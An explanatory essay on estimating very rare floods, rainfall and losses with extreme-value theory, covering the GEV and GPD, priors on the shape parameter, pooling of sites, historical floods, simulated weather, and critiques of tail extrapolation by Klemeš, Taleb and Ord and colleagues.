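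The GPD also follows from the GEV. At high levels, −log G(y) nearly equals the expected number of independent exceedances of y in a year. Dividing the expected number above u + x by the expected number above u gives the share of exceedances that pass the threshold u by more than x. This ratio is the GPD formula. Balkema and de Haan (1974) and Pickands (1975) established the GPD as a limit. Smith and Weissman explain that Pickands proved that excesses over a rising threshold approach a GPD if and only if rescaled maxima approach a GEV.

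The usual method for applying this result goes back to Davison and Smith's *Models for Exceedances over High Thresholds* (1990), and thousands of later papers have used it. It assumes that exceedances follow a Poisson process, occurring independently at a constant average rate, and that their sizes are independent draws from a GPD.

Threshold stability is partly testable. If the GPD holds above u and ξ is below 1, the average excess over a higher threshold v is (σ + ξ(v − u))/(1 − ξ), which plots as a straight line against v. Coles drew this plot for 17,531 daily rainfall totals. It curved up to about 30 mm, was roughly straight from 30 to 60 mm, and then dropped sharply. Only six days had more than 60 mm of rain, so he gave the drop little weight and fitted a GPD to the 152 totals above 30 mm. This was sensible, but with so few days at the top of the range, the test has the least power nearest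 the levels an engineer cares about.

### What the theorems leave open

The extremal types theorem assumes independent observations from a single distribution. Davison and colleagues note that independence can be relaxed, since under mild conditions the maxima of a stationary series have a GEV limit even when neighbouring values depend on each other. Stationarity is harder to relax, which is why Coles prefers to describe a level as having a low probability of being exceeded in a given year under current conditions, rather than as a "1000-year return level".

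The theorem also applies only if a limit of this kind exists, and some distributions have none. One example is a distribution with a tail so heavy that P(X > x) = 1/log x, for which no choice of constants gives a limit. The familiar continuous distributions do have one, and it is reasonable to expect the same of sea levels or rainfall, but no finite record can prove it.

A more serious gap is that real maxima come from blocks of finite size. For exponential observations, Coles subtracts log n from the maximum and obtains the distribution [1 − e^(−x)/n]^n, which approaches the GEV exp(−e^(−x)) as n grows. With 365 observations a year, the two always differ by less than 0.001. Maxima of normal observations converge far more slowly. With real data, the analyst does not know the underlying distribution, so cannot calculate how close the maxima are to their limit.

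The theorem ensures that the absolute error in the probability shrinks as the blocks grow, but a small absolute error can still be large relative to a tail probability. An error of 0.001 is negligible for a level with a yearly exceedance probability of one half. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, an error of that size could give an estimate anywhere from zero to about 1 in 900. In the exponential example the approximation is excellent in the tail too, but the theorem does not guarantee this in general.

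Davison describes extreme-value models as "asymptotically-justified" but "never exactly correct". Coles uses the term "extreme value paradigm" for using a mathematical limit as an approximation at finite levels, and warns against treating the approximation as exact.

### The act of faith

To bridge this gap, the analyst assumes that mathematical regularities in the unseen part of the tail extend back into the observed part. Davison and colleagues described this assumption in 2012 as an act of faith.

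The regularities are those of regular variation. For a heavy tail, this means that at high enough levels, multiplying the level by a fixed factor divides the exceedance probability by a roughly fixed factor. With a shape of 0.5, for instance, each doubling of the level divides the probability by about four. The "act of faith" is the belief that this mathematics applies to the practical case at hand.

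Extreme-value theory gives a reason to expect a particular pattern far out in the tail, provided that a limit exists, whereas someone who extends a convenient curve simply assumes that the pattern in the data continues. The analyst's main assumption when using the theory is that the limiting pattern has already begun within the record. This assumption would fail if, for example, the most extreme surges came from a rare kind of storm that has not occurred since measurements began. The far tail might well follow a GPD, but the record would contain no information about its shape.

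Coles makes the same admission in his preface, saying that extrapolating to unseen levels takes a "leap of faith" even with a theoretical rationale. He says it implicitly assumes that the mechanism underlying the physical process is "sufficiently smooth" to allow extrapolation. He also says that an analyst can't check whether such an extrapolation is valid. A good fit to the observed extremes is necessary for this but not sufficient.

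### Why a wide interval can be a correct answer

Davison and colleagues concede that the resulting confidence intervals can be "alarmingly wide", but add that this "seems to be intrinsic to the problem". If tails with very different consequences fit the record almost equally well, a correct method must account for all of them. An interval can be much narrower only if the analyst has extra information or has excluded some of these tails by assumption.

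The Port Pirie data show the effect of such an assumption. The estimated shape is close to zero, with a 95% profile interval of −0.21 to 0.17, so an analyst could fix it at zero and use the Gumbel distribution instead of the full GEV. Both models fit well. With the shape free, the 95% profile interval for the 100-year level runs from 4.50 to 5.27 metres. Under the Gumbel distribution, the usual large-sample formulas give an interval of about 4.6 to 5.0 metres, roughly half as wide. Coles recommends the wider interval because the data make a shape of zero plausible but don't rule out other values. For rainfall, another reason to distrust the Gumbel interval is that Koutsoyiannis, in *Statistics of extremes and estimation of extreme rainfall*, argues on theoretical grounds that hydrological extremes are unlikely to follow a Gumbel distribution.

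Rainfall at Maiquetía is a more dramatic case. Davison fitted a GEV to the yearly maxima up to 1998, leaving out the 410 mm of December 1999, and estimated a shape parameter of 0.14 with a standard error of 0.16. The table gives the yearly probability of at least 410 mm for different shapes, with the location and scale fixed at his estimates.

| Shape parameter ξ | Yearly probability of 410 mm or more |
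|---|---|
| 0 (Gumbel) | 1 in 110 million |
| 0.14 (the estimate) | 1 in 9,400 |
| 0.30 (one standard error higher) | 1 in 530 |

Someone who looked only at the best estimate in 1998 would have dismissed such a day as a 10,000-year event, even though the range of uncertainty included a probability near 1 in 500. When Davison included 1999, the estimated shape parameter rose to 0.36, and the fitted model gives a probability of about 1 in 260. That figure is probably too high, because the series stops just after its largest value, and Davison warns that ignoring this biases estimates of risk upwards. The example still supports Davison's side of the argument, because the range was far more informative than the best estimate.

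Even a wide interval can be too narrow. Coles advises treating the stated uncertainty of a return level as a lower bound, because it leaves out uncertainty about the model. The case for extrapolating and reporting such intervals therefore depends on evidence that they contain the true value as often as they should.

### The argument from necessity

Defenders also argue that extrapolation is unavoidable. Coles grants that it is "easy to be cynical" about extreme-value theory and that he has no simple defence of it, except that applications require extrapolation and a technique with some rationale is better than one without. In 2001 he saw no serious competitor. Davison and his co-authors similarly call mathematically justified inferences for spatial extremes "urgently needed in applications" in their *Rejoinder to "Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes"* (2012).

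In *Modelling Extremal Events* (1997), Embrechts, Klüppelberg and Mikosch argued that scientists asked how high to build a Dutch sea dike "cannot duck the question" by declaring extrapolation inadmissible. They also quoted two colleagues from an article in *New Scientist*. Richard Smith said that there would always be "an element of doubt", but that extreme-value theory makes the best use of the available data. Jonathan Tawn said that the theory "cannot do magic" but does much better than "empirical curve-fitting and guesswork". He added that people without well-founded methods will "just use dubious ones instead".

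Needing an estimate is not a reason to believe it. The Delta Committee had many decades of water levels from Hook of Holland. With only ten years of records, it would have needed a dike height just as urgently, but its estimate would have deserved much less trust.

The argument from necessity is better understood as a comparison between methods. Any dike height leaves some probability of flooding, even if nobody has estimated it. If people are going to choose a height anyway, Tawn is right that extrapolation should be judged against the methods they would otherwise use. Extreme-value theory has an advantage over those methods because its families of distributions are the only ones that stay consistent when the block length or threshold changes, and the only possible limits if a limit exists.

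But the best method available may still be a poor one. Tawn compared extreme-value theory with guesswork, but not with the approach that critics of tail estimates prefer, which is to make decisions that do not depend on a precise probability.

The demand for a number is also in some tension with the defence of wide intervals. For the invented tide gauge of the previous section, the 95% interval for the 10,000-year level was roughly 70 to 570 cm, but a builder still has to pick one height. Davison suggests predicting future events directly, which in a Bayesian analysis means averaging the predictions over all parameter values, each weighted by its probability given the data and the prior. For the tide gauge, the best-fitting parameters gave a probability of 1 in 10,000 of exceeding 169 cm. Averaging over the normal approximation to the parameters' uncertainty raises it to about 1 in 2,000,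 mainly because parameter values that imply heavier tails contribute so much. This gives the builder a single number that accounts for estimation uncertainty, but not for the possibility that the GPD is the wrong model for the tail.

Coles gives an example of a well-founded model failing in this way. He fitted a GEV distribution to the breaking strengths of 63 glass fibres, reversing the signs so that the weakest fibres became the largest values. The model fitted the data acceptably, but when extrapolated it allows breaking strengths as low as −1.59 units and gives about 1 fibre in 5,000 a strength below zero, which is physically impossible. Neither the 63 measurements nor the limit theorem prevents this. Coles concludes that "caution and physical knowledge" should temper extrapolation to very high levels.

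## The case for adding knowledge from outside the record

Some statisticians and hydrologists go further than Coles and argue that 50 or 80 years of data can't determine the shape of the tail, so the analyst has to add information from elsewhere. It can come from other gauges, floods people noted before there were instruments, weather simulations, physical upper limits, or the ordinary events that an extreme-value fit leaves out.

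The main worry about outside information is that it has most influence where the record has no data, so it can't be checked against the record. Defenders reply that leaving the shape parameter free is also a choice. An analyst who uses only the exceedances at one gauge treats a shape of 0.4 as no less plausible beforehand than a shape of 0, even though other gauges may give good reason to doubt a value as high as 0.4.

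### A prior on the shape parameter

A Bayesian analyst can express outside knowledge as a prior distribution for the shape parameter ξ. If the prior is normal with mean μ and standard deviation s, the analyst adds a penalty to the log-likelihood of the data and maximises the sum:

log-likelihood(σ, ξ) − (ξ − μ)²/(2s²)

If the data alone give an estimate ξ̂ with standard error e, the combined estimate is roughly an average of ξ̂ and μ with weights 1/e² and 1/s². Its standard error is 1/√(1/e² + 1/s²).

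In *Accounting for Seasonality in Extreme Sea Level Estimation*, D'Arcy, Tawn and colleagues (2022) used this method for four British tide gauges. One is at Heysham, where regulators require an accurate estimate of the 10,000-year sea level for two nuclear power stations. Because tides are predictable, they needed a tail model only for the skew surge, the difference between the highest water level in a tidal cycle and the predicted high tide. They fitted a GPD to the top 5% of surges in each month.

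The record at Sheerness, on the Thames Estuary, ran only from 1980 to 2016. Adding a normal prior for the shape parameter, with mean 0.0119 and standard deviation 0.0343, narrowed the 95% interval for the 10,000-year level by 2.5 metres. The interval for the shape parameter was −0.039 to 0.054 with the prior, and −0.029 to 0.10 in a slightly simpler model without it. The second interval implies a standard error of about 0.033, close to the prior's standard deviation, so the prior carried about as much information on the shape parameter as the whole Sheerness record.

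For the invented tide gauge, the same prior would lower the estimated 10,000-year level from 169 cm to about 117 cm. The interval would shrink from roughly 70–570 cm to roughly 84–166 cm, a range that excludes the original estimate.

The prior came from the Environment Agency's *Coastal flood boundary conditions for the UK 2018 update technical report*. The agency, which is responsible for flood defence in England, estimated the shape separately at 53 gauges, using 14 thresholds at each. It then used the mean and spread of these estimates to constrain the shape at every gauge. It justified this on the grounds that there is "no physical expectation for a spatial variation in the shape parameter".

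Some of the narrowing at Sheerness is justified. The spread of 0.0343 includes the estimation error at each gauge, so the true shapes may vary less than the prior implies. But neighbouring gauges record many of the same storms, so their errors don't cancel as independent errors would. If the past half-century was unusually calm around Britain, the prior will be too low everywhere. Sheerness was also one of the 53 gauges, so its data count twice, though this matters little among so many.

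A more serious problem is how D'Arcy and colleagues calculated the interval. They created 200 artificial records by resampling short stretches of the real one, and refitted the model to each with the same prior. When the prior and the data have equal weight, the estimate varies only about half as much between samples as it would without the prior, even if the prior is centred on the wrong value. The narrower interval therefore does not account for the possibility that Sheerness differs from the other gauges. The researchers support their assumption of a common shape by pointing out that the intervals for their four sites overlap, but intervals this wide would overlap even if the shapes differed enough to matter.

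Expert judgement can also supply a prior. *Bayesian prior elicitation and selection for extreme values* (Bousquet and Keller, 2018) combines 29 yearly rainfall maxima from Corsica with the judgement of an expert who knew a nearby station. The expert put the quartiles of the yearly maximum at 75, 100 and 150 mm. Bousquet and Keller turned these into a prior equivalent to a chosen number of "virtual" observations, settling on five for the heavy-tailed and bounded models.

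Policy makers distrust priors as subjective. Stating the number of virtual observations at least shows how much weight the expert's opinion receives. But the heavy-tailed prior and the prior with an upper endpoint both matched the expert's quartiles to within about one percentage point, so the expert's knowledge of ordinary years did not reveal which kind of tail the rainfall has.

### Pooling many sites

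The Environment Agency's prior already pools information across gauges. A stricter method, regional frequency analysis, groups similar sites and assumes they all have exactly the same shape parameter. If ten gauges like the invented gauge shared a shape parameter and had independent extremes, the standard error of its estimate would fall from 0.11 to 0.035.

Rainfall data are available for far more sites. *Rainfall extremes* (Serinaldi and Kilsby, 2014) describes an analysis by Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis of yearly maxima of daily rainfall at 15,137 stations worldwide, with records of 40 to 163 years. The estimated shape parameter depended on record length. For records of 40 to 50 years, it averaged 0.077 and 72% of estimates were positive. For records of at least 121 years, it averaged 0.116 and 91% were positive.

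To separate the effect of length from differences between stations, they took about 5,000 of the longer records and cut them into pieces of 10 to 115 years. For pieces of n years, the following curves described the mean and standard deviation of the estimates:

mean: m_n = 0.114 − 0.69 · n^(−0.98)

standard deviation: s_n = 0.045 + 1.27 · n^(−0.70)

At 10 years the mean is only 0.04, so short records tend to make the tail look lighter than it is. At 50 years the mean is 0.099 and the standard deviation 0.127. As n grows, the standard deviation approaches 0.045, which Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis interpret as the real variation between places. Most of the apparent variation among 50-year records is thus estimation error. They propose correcting each estimate ξ̂ accordingly:

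corrected shape = 0.114 + (0.045/s_n) · (ξ̂ − m_n)

For a 50-year record, the correction raises a shape estimate of −0.10, which implies an upper endpoint, to about 0.04. It lowers an estimate of 0.30 to about 0.19. After the correction, 99% of shapes should lie between roughly 0 and 0.23. The uncertainty about the shape at any one station falls by almost two-thirds, but the correction is an extrapolation from pieces of at most 115 years to records of unlimited length.

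Serinaldi and Kilsby question whether the positive shape estimates reflect heavy tails. They fitted GPDs to 1,898 rainfall series from 1970–2011 and 113 series from 1900–2011. When they lowered the threshold, the shape estimates became less variable and their average moved towards positive values. They suggest that mixing extreme and ordinary rainfall can make an exponential tail look heavy, and that fluctuations in the rainfall distribution over time can do the same in long records. If these effects bias all the stations in the same way, pooling the stations won't remove the bias.

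Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis had anticipated part of this objection. They calculated the distribution of yearly maxima for a model of daily rainfall in which the maxima theoretically converge to a Gumbel distribution, which has a shape of zero. A GEV with a shape of 0.10 still described the maxima better than the Gumbel, which greatly underestimated the rarest events. The GEV overestimated them, which is the safer error when designing a dam. This result supports using the pooled shape as a cautious approximation, but it weakens the claim that rainfall really has a heavy tail.

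Researchers also use pooled shapes for other quantities. In *Robust Parameter Estimation for Snow Load Induced by Annual Maximum Snow Accumulation*, Britto and Bean (2026) combined the rainfall results with a study of snowfall in the French Alps to obtain a prior for the weight of snow on the ground, which limits the shape to between −0.1 and 0.23. In simulations, the prior reduced the error of the shape estimate, especially for small samples. They applied it to 9,715 stations.

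The prior gives zero probability to any shape outside its range, so no amount of data could move the estimate there. The Alpine study had itself found one shape of about 0.40, under strong warming. Britto and Bean chose the range partly because shapes beyond ±0.25 produce impractical extrapolations. Such extrapolations are a good reason to suspect an estimation error when a short record gives a shape beyond ±0.25, but they do not show that the true shape is smaller.

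### Floods from before the instruments

Chronicles, marks on buildings and layers of sediment can preserve evidence of floods from before anyone installed a gauge. This evidence works like Bousquet and Keller's virtual observations, except that the events were real. The analyst needs only the number of floods above a known level, high enough that people would have recorded every one, rather than a complete series.

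Suppose that marks on a harbour wall near the invented tide gauge show exactly one flood more than 100 cm above the threshold in the previous 450 years. With two exceedances a year on average, the expected number of such floods is

M = 450 × 2 × [1 + 100ξ/σ]^(−1/ξ)

If the floods are independent, the number k that occur follows a Poisson distribution, so the analyst adds k · log M − M to the log-likelihood of the gauge data. The parameters estimated from the gauge alone, a scale of 10 cm and a shape of 0.1, give M = 0.88, which agrees well with one flood. A shape of 0.3, with the scale adjusted to fit the gauge, would give an M of about 5, and a shape of zero would give about 0.1.

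| Evidence used | Estimated 10,000-year level | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years of gauge data | 169 cm | 70–570 cm |
| Gauge data and the 450-year history | about 174 cm | about 110–340 cm |

These figures use the same normal approximation to the gauge likelihood as before. Adding one old flood to the analysis, even without its exact height, cuts the width of the interval by more than half. Much of the added information comes from the long stretch without other floods, which is evidence against the heaviest tails.

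The result depends on the history being complete. If four floods had passed the 100 cm level and three of them had left no trace, the correct estimate would be about 290 cm instead of 174. Historians can reduce the risk of missing floods by choosing a higher level, since people are less likely to overlook a larger disaster, but then they have fewer floods to count.

The analysis also assumes that conditions were the same throughout the 500 years. The Environment Agency corrects the Sheerness record for a rise in mean sea level of 1.81 mm a year. At a constant rate, that would amount to 36 cm over two centuries, so an old flood mark can be badly misleading without a correction. Changes in the storms are harder to correct for. D'Arcy and Tawn (2022), in *Accounting for climate change in extreme sea level estimation*, warn that uncertainty at a single site can easily hide a difference between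 the trend in extreme levels and the trend in the mean. The modern gauge record may be too short to show whether the earlier centuries are comparable with the present.

### Simulated weather

Climate models can produce many more years of weather than anyone has observed. *High risk of unprecedented UK rainfall in the current climate* (Thompson, Dunstone and colleagues, 2017) used a large set of simulations to study the winter of 2013/14, when rain caused more than £1 billion in clean-up costs in the Thames valley. The paper called the method UNSEEN, which stands for "UNprecedented Simulated Extremes in ENsembles" (Thompson, Eade and colleagues, 2018, *High Risk of Unprecedented U.K. Rainfall*).

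*High risk of 'unprecedented' winter rainfall*, a summary from the Royal Meteorological Society, describes how researchers ran a climate model hundreds of times for the climate of 1981–2015. The runs produced thousands of possible winters, so the researchers could count how often rainfall exceeded the observed record without fitting a curve to the tail. Each winter, south-east England had a 7% chance of a record month, and there was a 34% chance of a regional record somewhere in the parts of England and Wales they studied.

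For probabilities of this size, simulation almost eliminates the uncertainty due to a small sample. With 2,000 simulated winters, the standard error of a 7% probability is about 0.6 percentage points. But 2,000 winters would have an 82% chance of containing no 1-in-10,000-year event, so for dikes and dams the analyst would have to simulate many more years or still extrapolate.

Machine learning has made it practical to simulate many more years of weather. Paciorek and Cooley (2025), in *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles*, generated 10,560 years of weather for the United States with ACE2, a program that imitates a climate model with a fraction of the computing. Its developers had trained it on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather with 83 years available. Paciorek and Cooley fitted GPDs to the simulated rainfall and compared the 1,000-year and 10,000-year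 levels from the fits with direct counts. When the threshold was high enough, the two agreed closely.

That threshold left 499 exceedances at each location, or about one every 21 years. An 83-year record would contain only about four. The comparison supports extrapolating with the GPD from that threshold, but no real rain gauge has operated long enough to use it.

The simulations also contradict the pooled rainfall records. At that threshold, 56% of the estimated shapes were negative, whereas Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis considered a negative shape completely inappropriate for rainfall. Paciorek and Cooley suggest that earlier studies may have found positive shapes partly because short records made them use low thresholds. They also accept that the program's extremes may differ from real ones. The program calculates averages over areas about 100 km across and is known to smooth the weather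 in space, while a rain gauge measures one point. An analyst who wanted a prior for rainfall could draw opposite conclusions about the sign of the shape from these two very large bodies of evidence.

ACE2 produced more rain than the highest ERA5 values at many locations, so it wasn't merely repeating its training data. But this doesn't show that such rain occurs with the right frequency in its simulations. Paciorek and Cooley call it a "critical assumption" that ACE2 mimics real weather well.

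*Capturing Unseen Spatial Heat Extremes Through Dependence-Aware Generative Modeling* (2025) describes a test of part of that assumption using a 1,000-year climate simulation. The researchers trained a generator of heat extremes on 36 years of the simulation and compared its output with 660 withheld years, repeating the test with six different training periods. Such a test can show whether a generator recovers rare events from a short sample, but not whether the original simulation has the right rare events. *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (2026) reflects continuing interest in the method.

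Physical models can be wrong about extremes. The Environment Agency cites an earlier model of the European shelf that underestimated the 50-year surge along Britain's North Sea coast by 0.3 to 0.5 metres. The agency itself used a finer model to interpolate between gauges, and corrected the results to match the levels estimated at the gauges. Comparing a simulator with observations and removing the error is the usual reply to doubts about it. But the gauge's value for a 10,000-year level is itself an extrapolation, so agreement with it does not check the model against anything observed.

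Using simulations is easier to justify when they help to choose the structure of a statistical model. D'Arcy and colleagues suspected that large surges at Sheerness tended to be smaller on higher tides, but the interval they estimated from gauge data for the effect on the scale parameter ran from −0.026 to 0.0011, which includes zero. In 483 years of simulated surges, the estimate was almost the same, but the interval ran from −0.018 to −0.0081, which excludes zero. The gauge data provided a direct check on the size of the effect.

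### Using ordinary events as well

The metastatistical approach gets more information from the record itself by using every rainy day instead of only the extremes. If rain falls on n_i days in year i, and F_i(y) is the probability that such a day brings no more than y, then the probability that all n_i independent days stay at or below y is F_i(y) raised to the power n_i. Averaging over m years gives the distribution of the yearly maximum:

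P(Y ≤ y) ≈ (1/m) · [F_1(y)^(n_1) + … + F_m(y)^(n_m)]

The average over years matters because rainfall varies from year to year. Suppose it rains on 100 days a year and the daily amounts are exponentially distributed, with a mean of 10 mm in half the years and 15 mm in the other half. The 10,000-year level is then about 197 mm. Using the overall mean of 12.5 mm for every year would give only 173 mm.

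*Metastatistics of Extreme Values and its Application in Hydrology* (2012) introduced the method's name and applied the method to daily rainfall in Padova from 1725 to 2006, with gaps. It modeled ordinary days with the Weibull distribution, under which the probability of exceeding y is exp[−(y/c)^w]. Because this curve has only two parameters, an analyst can fit it to the roughly 100 rainy days in a single year.

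The obvious objection is that ordinary days may follow a different pattern from extreme ones, which is why statisticians came to fit the tail separately. In *The data-driven extreme value distribution*, Sandbichler and Hell (2026) found that in the Austrian Alps the Weibull version worked well for daily totals but underestimated the 100-year level of five-minute rainfall by about 50%.

The new method drops the Weibull curve. It replaces each observation with a small smooth curve, called a kernel, and adds these up to estimate F_i. The width of the kernel, its bandwidth, controls the amount of smoothing. When each method estimated the 100-year level from 10-year windows, the GEV estimate differed from the full-record value by more than 50% in about one window in five, while the new method's estimate did so in fewer than one in fifty.

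This is a large gain in stability, but it doesn't show equal accuracy. The stations had at most 33 years of data, so the 100-year level estimated from the full record was also an extrapolation.

Sandbichler and Hell also derive a condition for reliable extrapolation. With m years, n observations per year and shape ξ, it is

m < C · n^(1 + ξ/2)

where C depends on the kernel and on the unknown distribution. The condition ensures that their calculation of the best bandwidth has a proper minimum. It contains no return period, so it gives the same answer for the 100-year and the 10,000-year level. It is also harder to satisfy with more years of data, which would be strange for a limit on how far one can extrapolate.

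The kernel determines the estimate beyond the data. Sandbichler and Hell use a Gaussian kernel, so above the largest observation their estimated tail falls off like a Gaussian, whatever the real tail does. If the largest value in a 10-year window is well above the others, the estimated 100-year level is about 1.3 bandwidths above that value, and the 10,000-year level about 3.1. Sandbichler and Hell acknowledge that the kernel estimate converges slowly in the far tail. Their method avoids choosing a parametric family for ordinary rainfall, but at the 10,000-year level the kernel's shape determines the tail, as ξ does in the GPD, and the analyst chose that shape to smooth the data.

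## The case for bounds and precaution instead of estimates

Analysts can improve a tail estimate by pooling data from several gauges, counting old floods or simulating weather. Some critics think analysts should not make such estimates at all, or that nobody should base a decision on one. These critics would rather limit the possible damage, or work out the worst case consistent with the data.

### Curves that contain no hydrology

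The hydrologist Vít Klemeš criticized the practice of fitting curves to ranked floods. In *Tall Tales about Tails of Hydrological Distributions. I* (2000), he disputed the claim that increasingly refined mathematics had made extrapolated tails more credible than those produced by the empirical methods of fifty years before. In *Fetishizing the fitting probability distribution functions and the L-moments in hydrology* (2002), he concluded that modern models were no more valid for rare events than curves extended "by eye", and quite likely less so.

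Most of his reasoning was already in *The Improbable Probabilities of Extreme Floods and Droughts* (1989). As premises and a conclusion, it runs:

1. An analyst who ranks a river's yearly maximum flows and fits a curve to them uses no knowledge of what caused the floods. The curve describes the record and adds nothing to it.
2. Past frequencies are probabilities for the future only if conditions stay constant and any past flood could recur with the same probability in any year.
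3. Neither is true of a real river over long periods, and the largest floods may come from a process that was inactive during the record.
4. The curve therefore gives no reason to believe a probability beyond the observations.
5. People who take a wrong number for a good estimate generally decide worse than people who know that they have no estimate and use qualitative information about how the river might flood.
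6. Conclusion: extrapolated flood probabilities are themselves a hazard, and hydrologists would gain more by studying the causes of floods.

Klemeš also argues that only a very long record would justify treating frequencies as probabilities, but that the longer the record, the less plausible it is that conditions stayed the same. Hydrologists can defend this assumption of stationarity much more easily for a 50-year record than for a 300-year one.

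His example of a hidden process comes from eastern Canada, where melting snow causes most of the yearly maximum floods but a stray hurricane can cause a far larger one. Suppose a hurricane reaches a river basin in one year out of 200 on average, and one in ten of these hurricanes causes a flood that overtops the dike. An 80-year record has a 67% chance of containing no hurricane. An analyst using such a record could describe the snowmelt floods perfectly and calculate a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of overtopping, but miss the 1 in 2,000 chance per year from hurricanes.

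He also objected that fitting a curve to all the yearly floods lets the smallest floods affect the estimate for the largest, even though the analyst assumes that the floods are independent. He thought L-moments, a popular fitting method, especially dangerous because they are insensitive to outliers, which are the only direct evidence about extreme floods. Threshold methods partly address this objection because they fit the GPD only to floods above the threshold, but they don't help when a kind of flood is missing from the record.

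Defenders of extrapolation accept much of this argument, and a stray hurricane would violate Coles's assumption that the mechanism is smooth. The argument's weakest premise is that admitting ignorance leads to better decisions. Klemeš gives no evidence for it, and knowing that a river could flood badly does not tell a builder whether to add one metre of height or three. The physical studies he recommends could help, but a builder using them to choose a height would still have to estimate how likely each flood is.

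Klemeš accepted fitted curves for some purposes. In *Keeping Techniques, Methods and Models in Perspective* (1999) he recalls using them as a young engineer designing reservoirs in Czechoslovakia. A reservoir averages its inflows over time, so choosing the wrong distribution seldom changed its calculated yearly reliability by more than 2%. He also accepted that actuaries do well with a model of human lifespans that has no upper limit. Koutsoyiannis (2012), in *Vít Klemeš*, quotes the passage behind this example, in which the probabilist William Feller put the model's chance of a 1,000-year life at one in a number with 10^36 zeros and called such absurdities harmless. They are harmless because no life insurer's income depends on 1,000-year lives, but a dike builder needs the extreme end of the curve, which is the part Klemeš distrusted.

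### What a heavy-tailed sample leaves out

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former trader, has a different objection. He does not oppose extrapolation as such. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) he criticises levee builders who treat the worst past flood as the worst possible one, and says that tracking future maxima takes "some intelligent extrapolation". His argument is about what a decision should rest on:

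1. People suffer losses, not probabilities, so the size of an event matters as well as its frequency.
2. If the tail is heavy enough, rare large events make up much of the average loss.
3. A sample of realistic size usually lacks the largest of these events, so its average is usually too low.
4. Even an accurate probability of passing some level does not show how far beyond it the loss may go.
5. Conclusion: where nobody can estimate the loss reliably, people should limit what they can lose instead of relying on a probability.

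Taleb (2020), in *What You See and What You Don't See*, calculates how much of the average a sample misses. Suppose that n independent losses follow an exact power law with shape ξ between 0 and 1. The share of the true mean that comes from losses larger than the largest in the sample is, on average,

Γ(2 − ξ) · n^(ξ − 1)

where Γ is the gamma function, whose value here lies between 0.88 and 1.

| Shape parameter ξ | Hidden share of the mean, n = 80 | Hidden share, n = 1,000 |
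|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 38% | 23% |

After n losses, the chance that the next one sets a record is 1/(n + 1) in every row. With a shape of 0.8 and 1,000 losses, an event with a chance of about 1 in 1,000 therefore accounts for nearly a quarter of the average loss. In Taleb's simulations of this case, the sample mean was below the true mean about 80% of the time.

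The table also shows that the argument is weak for rainfall, which typically has a shape near 0.1, so the hidden share of its mean is small. Taleb's warning applies much more strongly to insurance claims, war deaths and other losses with no obvious limit.

For such losses, Taleb prefers to estimate the shape, ξ, by maximum likelihood and calculate the mean from it as L/(1 − ξ), where L is the smallest possible loss. If an insurer had 100 past losses and estimated the shape at 0.8, the standard error would be 0.08 and the 95% interval about 0.64 to 0.96. The average loss could then be anywhere from 2.8 to 23 times L. When there is no reliable estimator, his advice is "Better stay home", unless something limits the maximum loss.

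A limit makes a large difference in this example. If the policy pays no more than 10 times L, the average payout lies between 2.3 and 3.2 times L over the same range of shapes, so the insurer no longer needs to know the tail well.

Taleb (2008), in *Errors, Robustness, and The Fourth Quadrant*, generalises the point by sorting decisions by whether the payoff is a simple yes or no or depends on the size of the event, and by whether the tail is thin or heavy. He considers statistics least reliable in the fourth quadrant, where tails are heavy and payoffs depend on size. A cap on the payout moves the insurer partly out of this quadrant.

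Taleb illustrates the change of approach with plane crashes. An ordinary crash kills perhaps 100 to 400 people, and safety work aims to make crashes rarer. If a single crash could kill everyone who had ever flown, he would work on reducing the effect of crashes instead of their frequency.

People who already live below sea level cannot avoid the risk by staying home, so they have to work with rough probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on catastrophic risks, makes the same argument from necessity. It also addresses the objection known as Pascal's mugging, which is that if tiny probabilities of disaster count, a large enough claimed disaster would justify prohibiting almost anything. For advanced AI, the essay answers that the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. That answer is itself a judgement of likelihood, and precaution needs such a judgement to distinguish dangers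 worth guarding against from arbitrary ones.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

A very small calculated probability has another weakness, which does not depend on heavy tails. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the probability of the disaster if the argument behind it is sound. Write X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound. Then

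P(X) = P(X given A) · P(A) + P(X given not A) · P(not A)

Suppose that a report calculates a probability of one in a billion, and that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. If it does, suppose that the disaster still has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The total is

P(X) = 10^(−9) × 0.999 + 10^(−3) × 10^(−3) ≈ 1.001 × 10^(−6)

This probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the possibility of error. Refining the calculation would make no practical difference unless it also made a flaw less likely.

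A flaw rate of one in a thousand is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a model of medical journal retractions, which suggests that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the best ones. Even hospital staff, who know that lives depend on their arithmetic, make dosing errors in about 1–2% of cases.

An estimate can be wrong because of its theory or model as well as its arithmetic. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because their model left out the reactions of lithium-7. Ord and colleagues therefore split the chance that an argument is sound into the chances that its theory is adequate, that its model is adequate given the theory, and that its calculations are correct. For a flood estimate, the theory would be that the distribution of maxima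 approaches a GEV, and the model would include the choice of threshold and the assumption of stationarity.

Their main test case is particle physics. One analysis put the risk that a collider at Brookhaven would turn the Earth into a hypothetical "strange matter" below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. The collider had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a real flaw. The safety case relied on the Earth and stars having survived natural collisions, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this, the bound fell below one in a trillion, so the flaw had not hidden a danger in this case.

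*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports a physicist's more extreme spoken estimate, that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below 10^(−40). A probability that small adds almost nothing to the total probability of disaster unless the chance of error is also extremely small.

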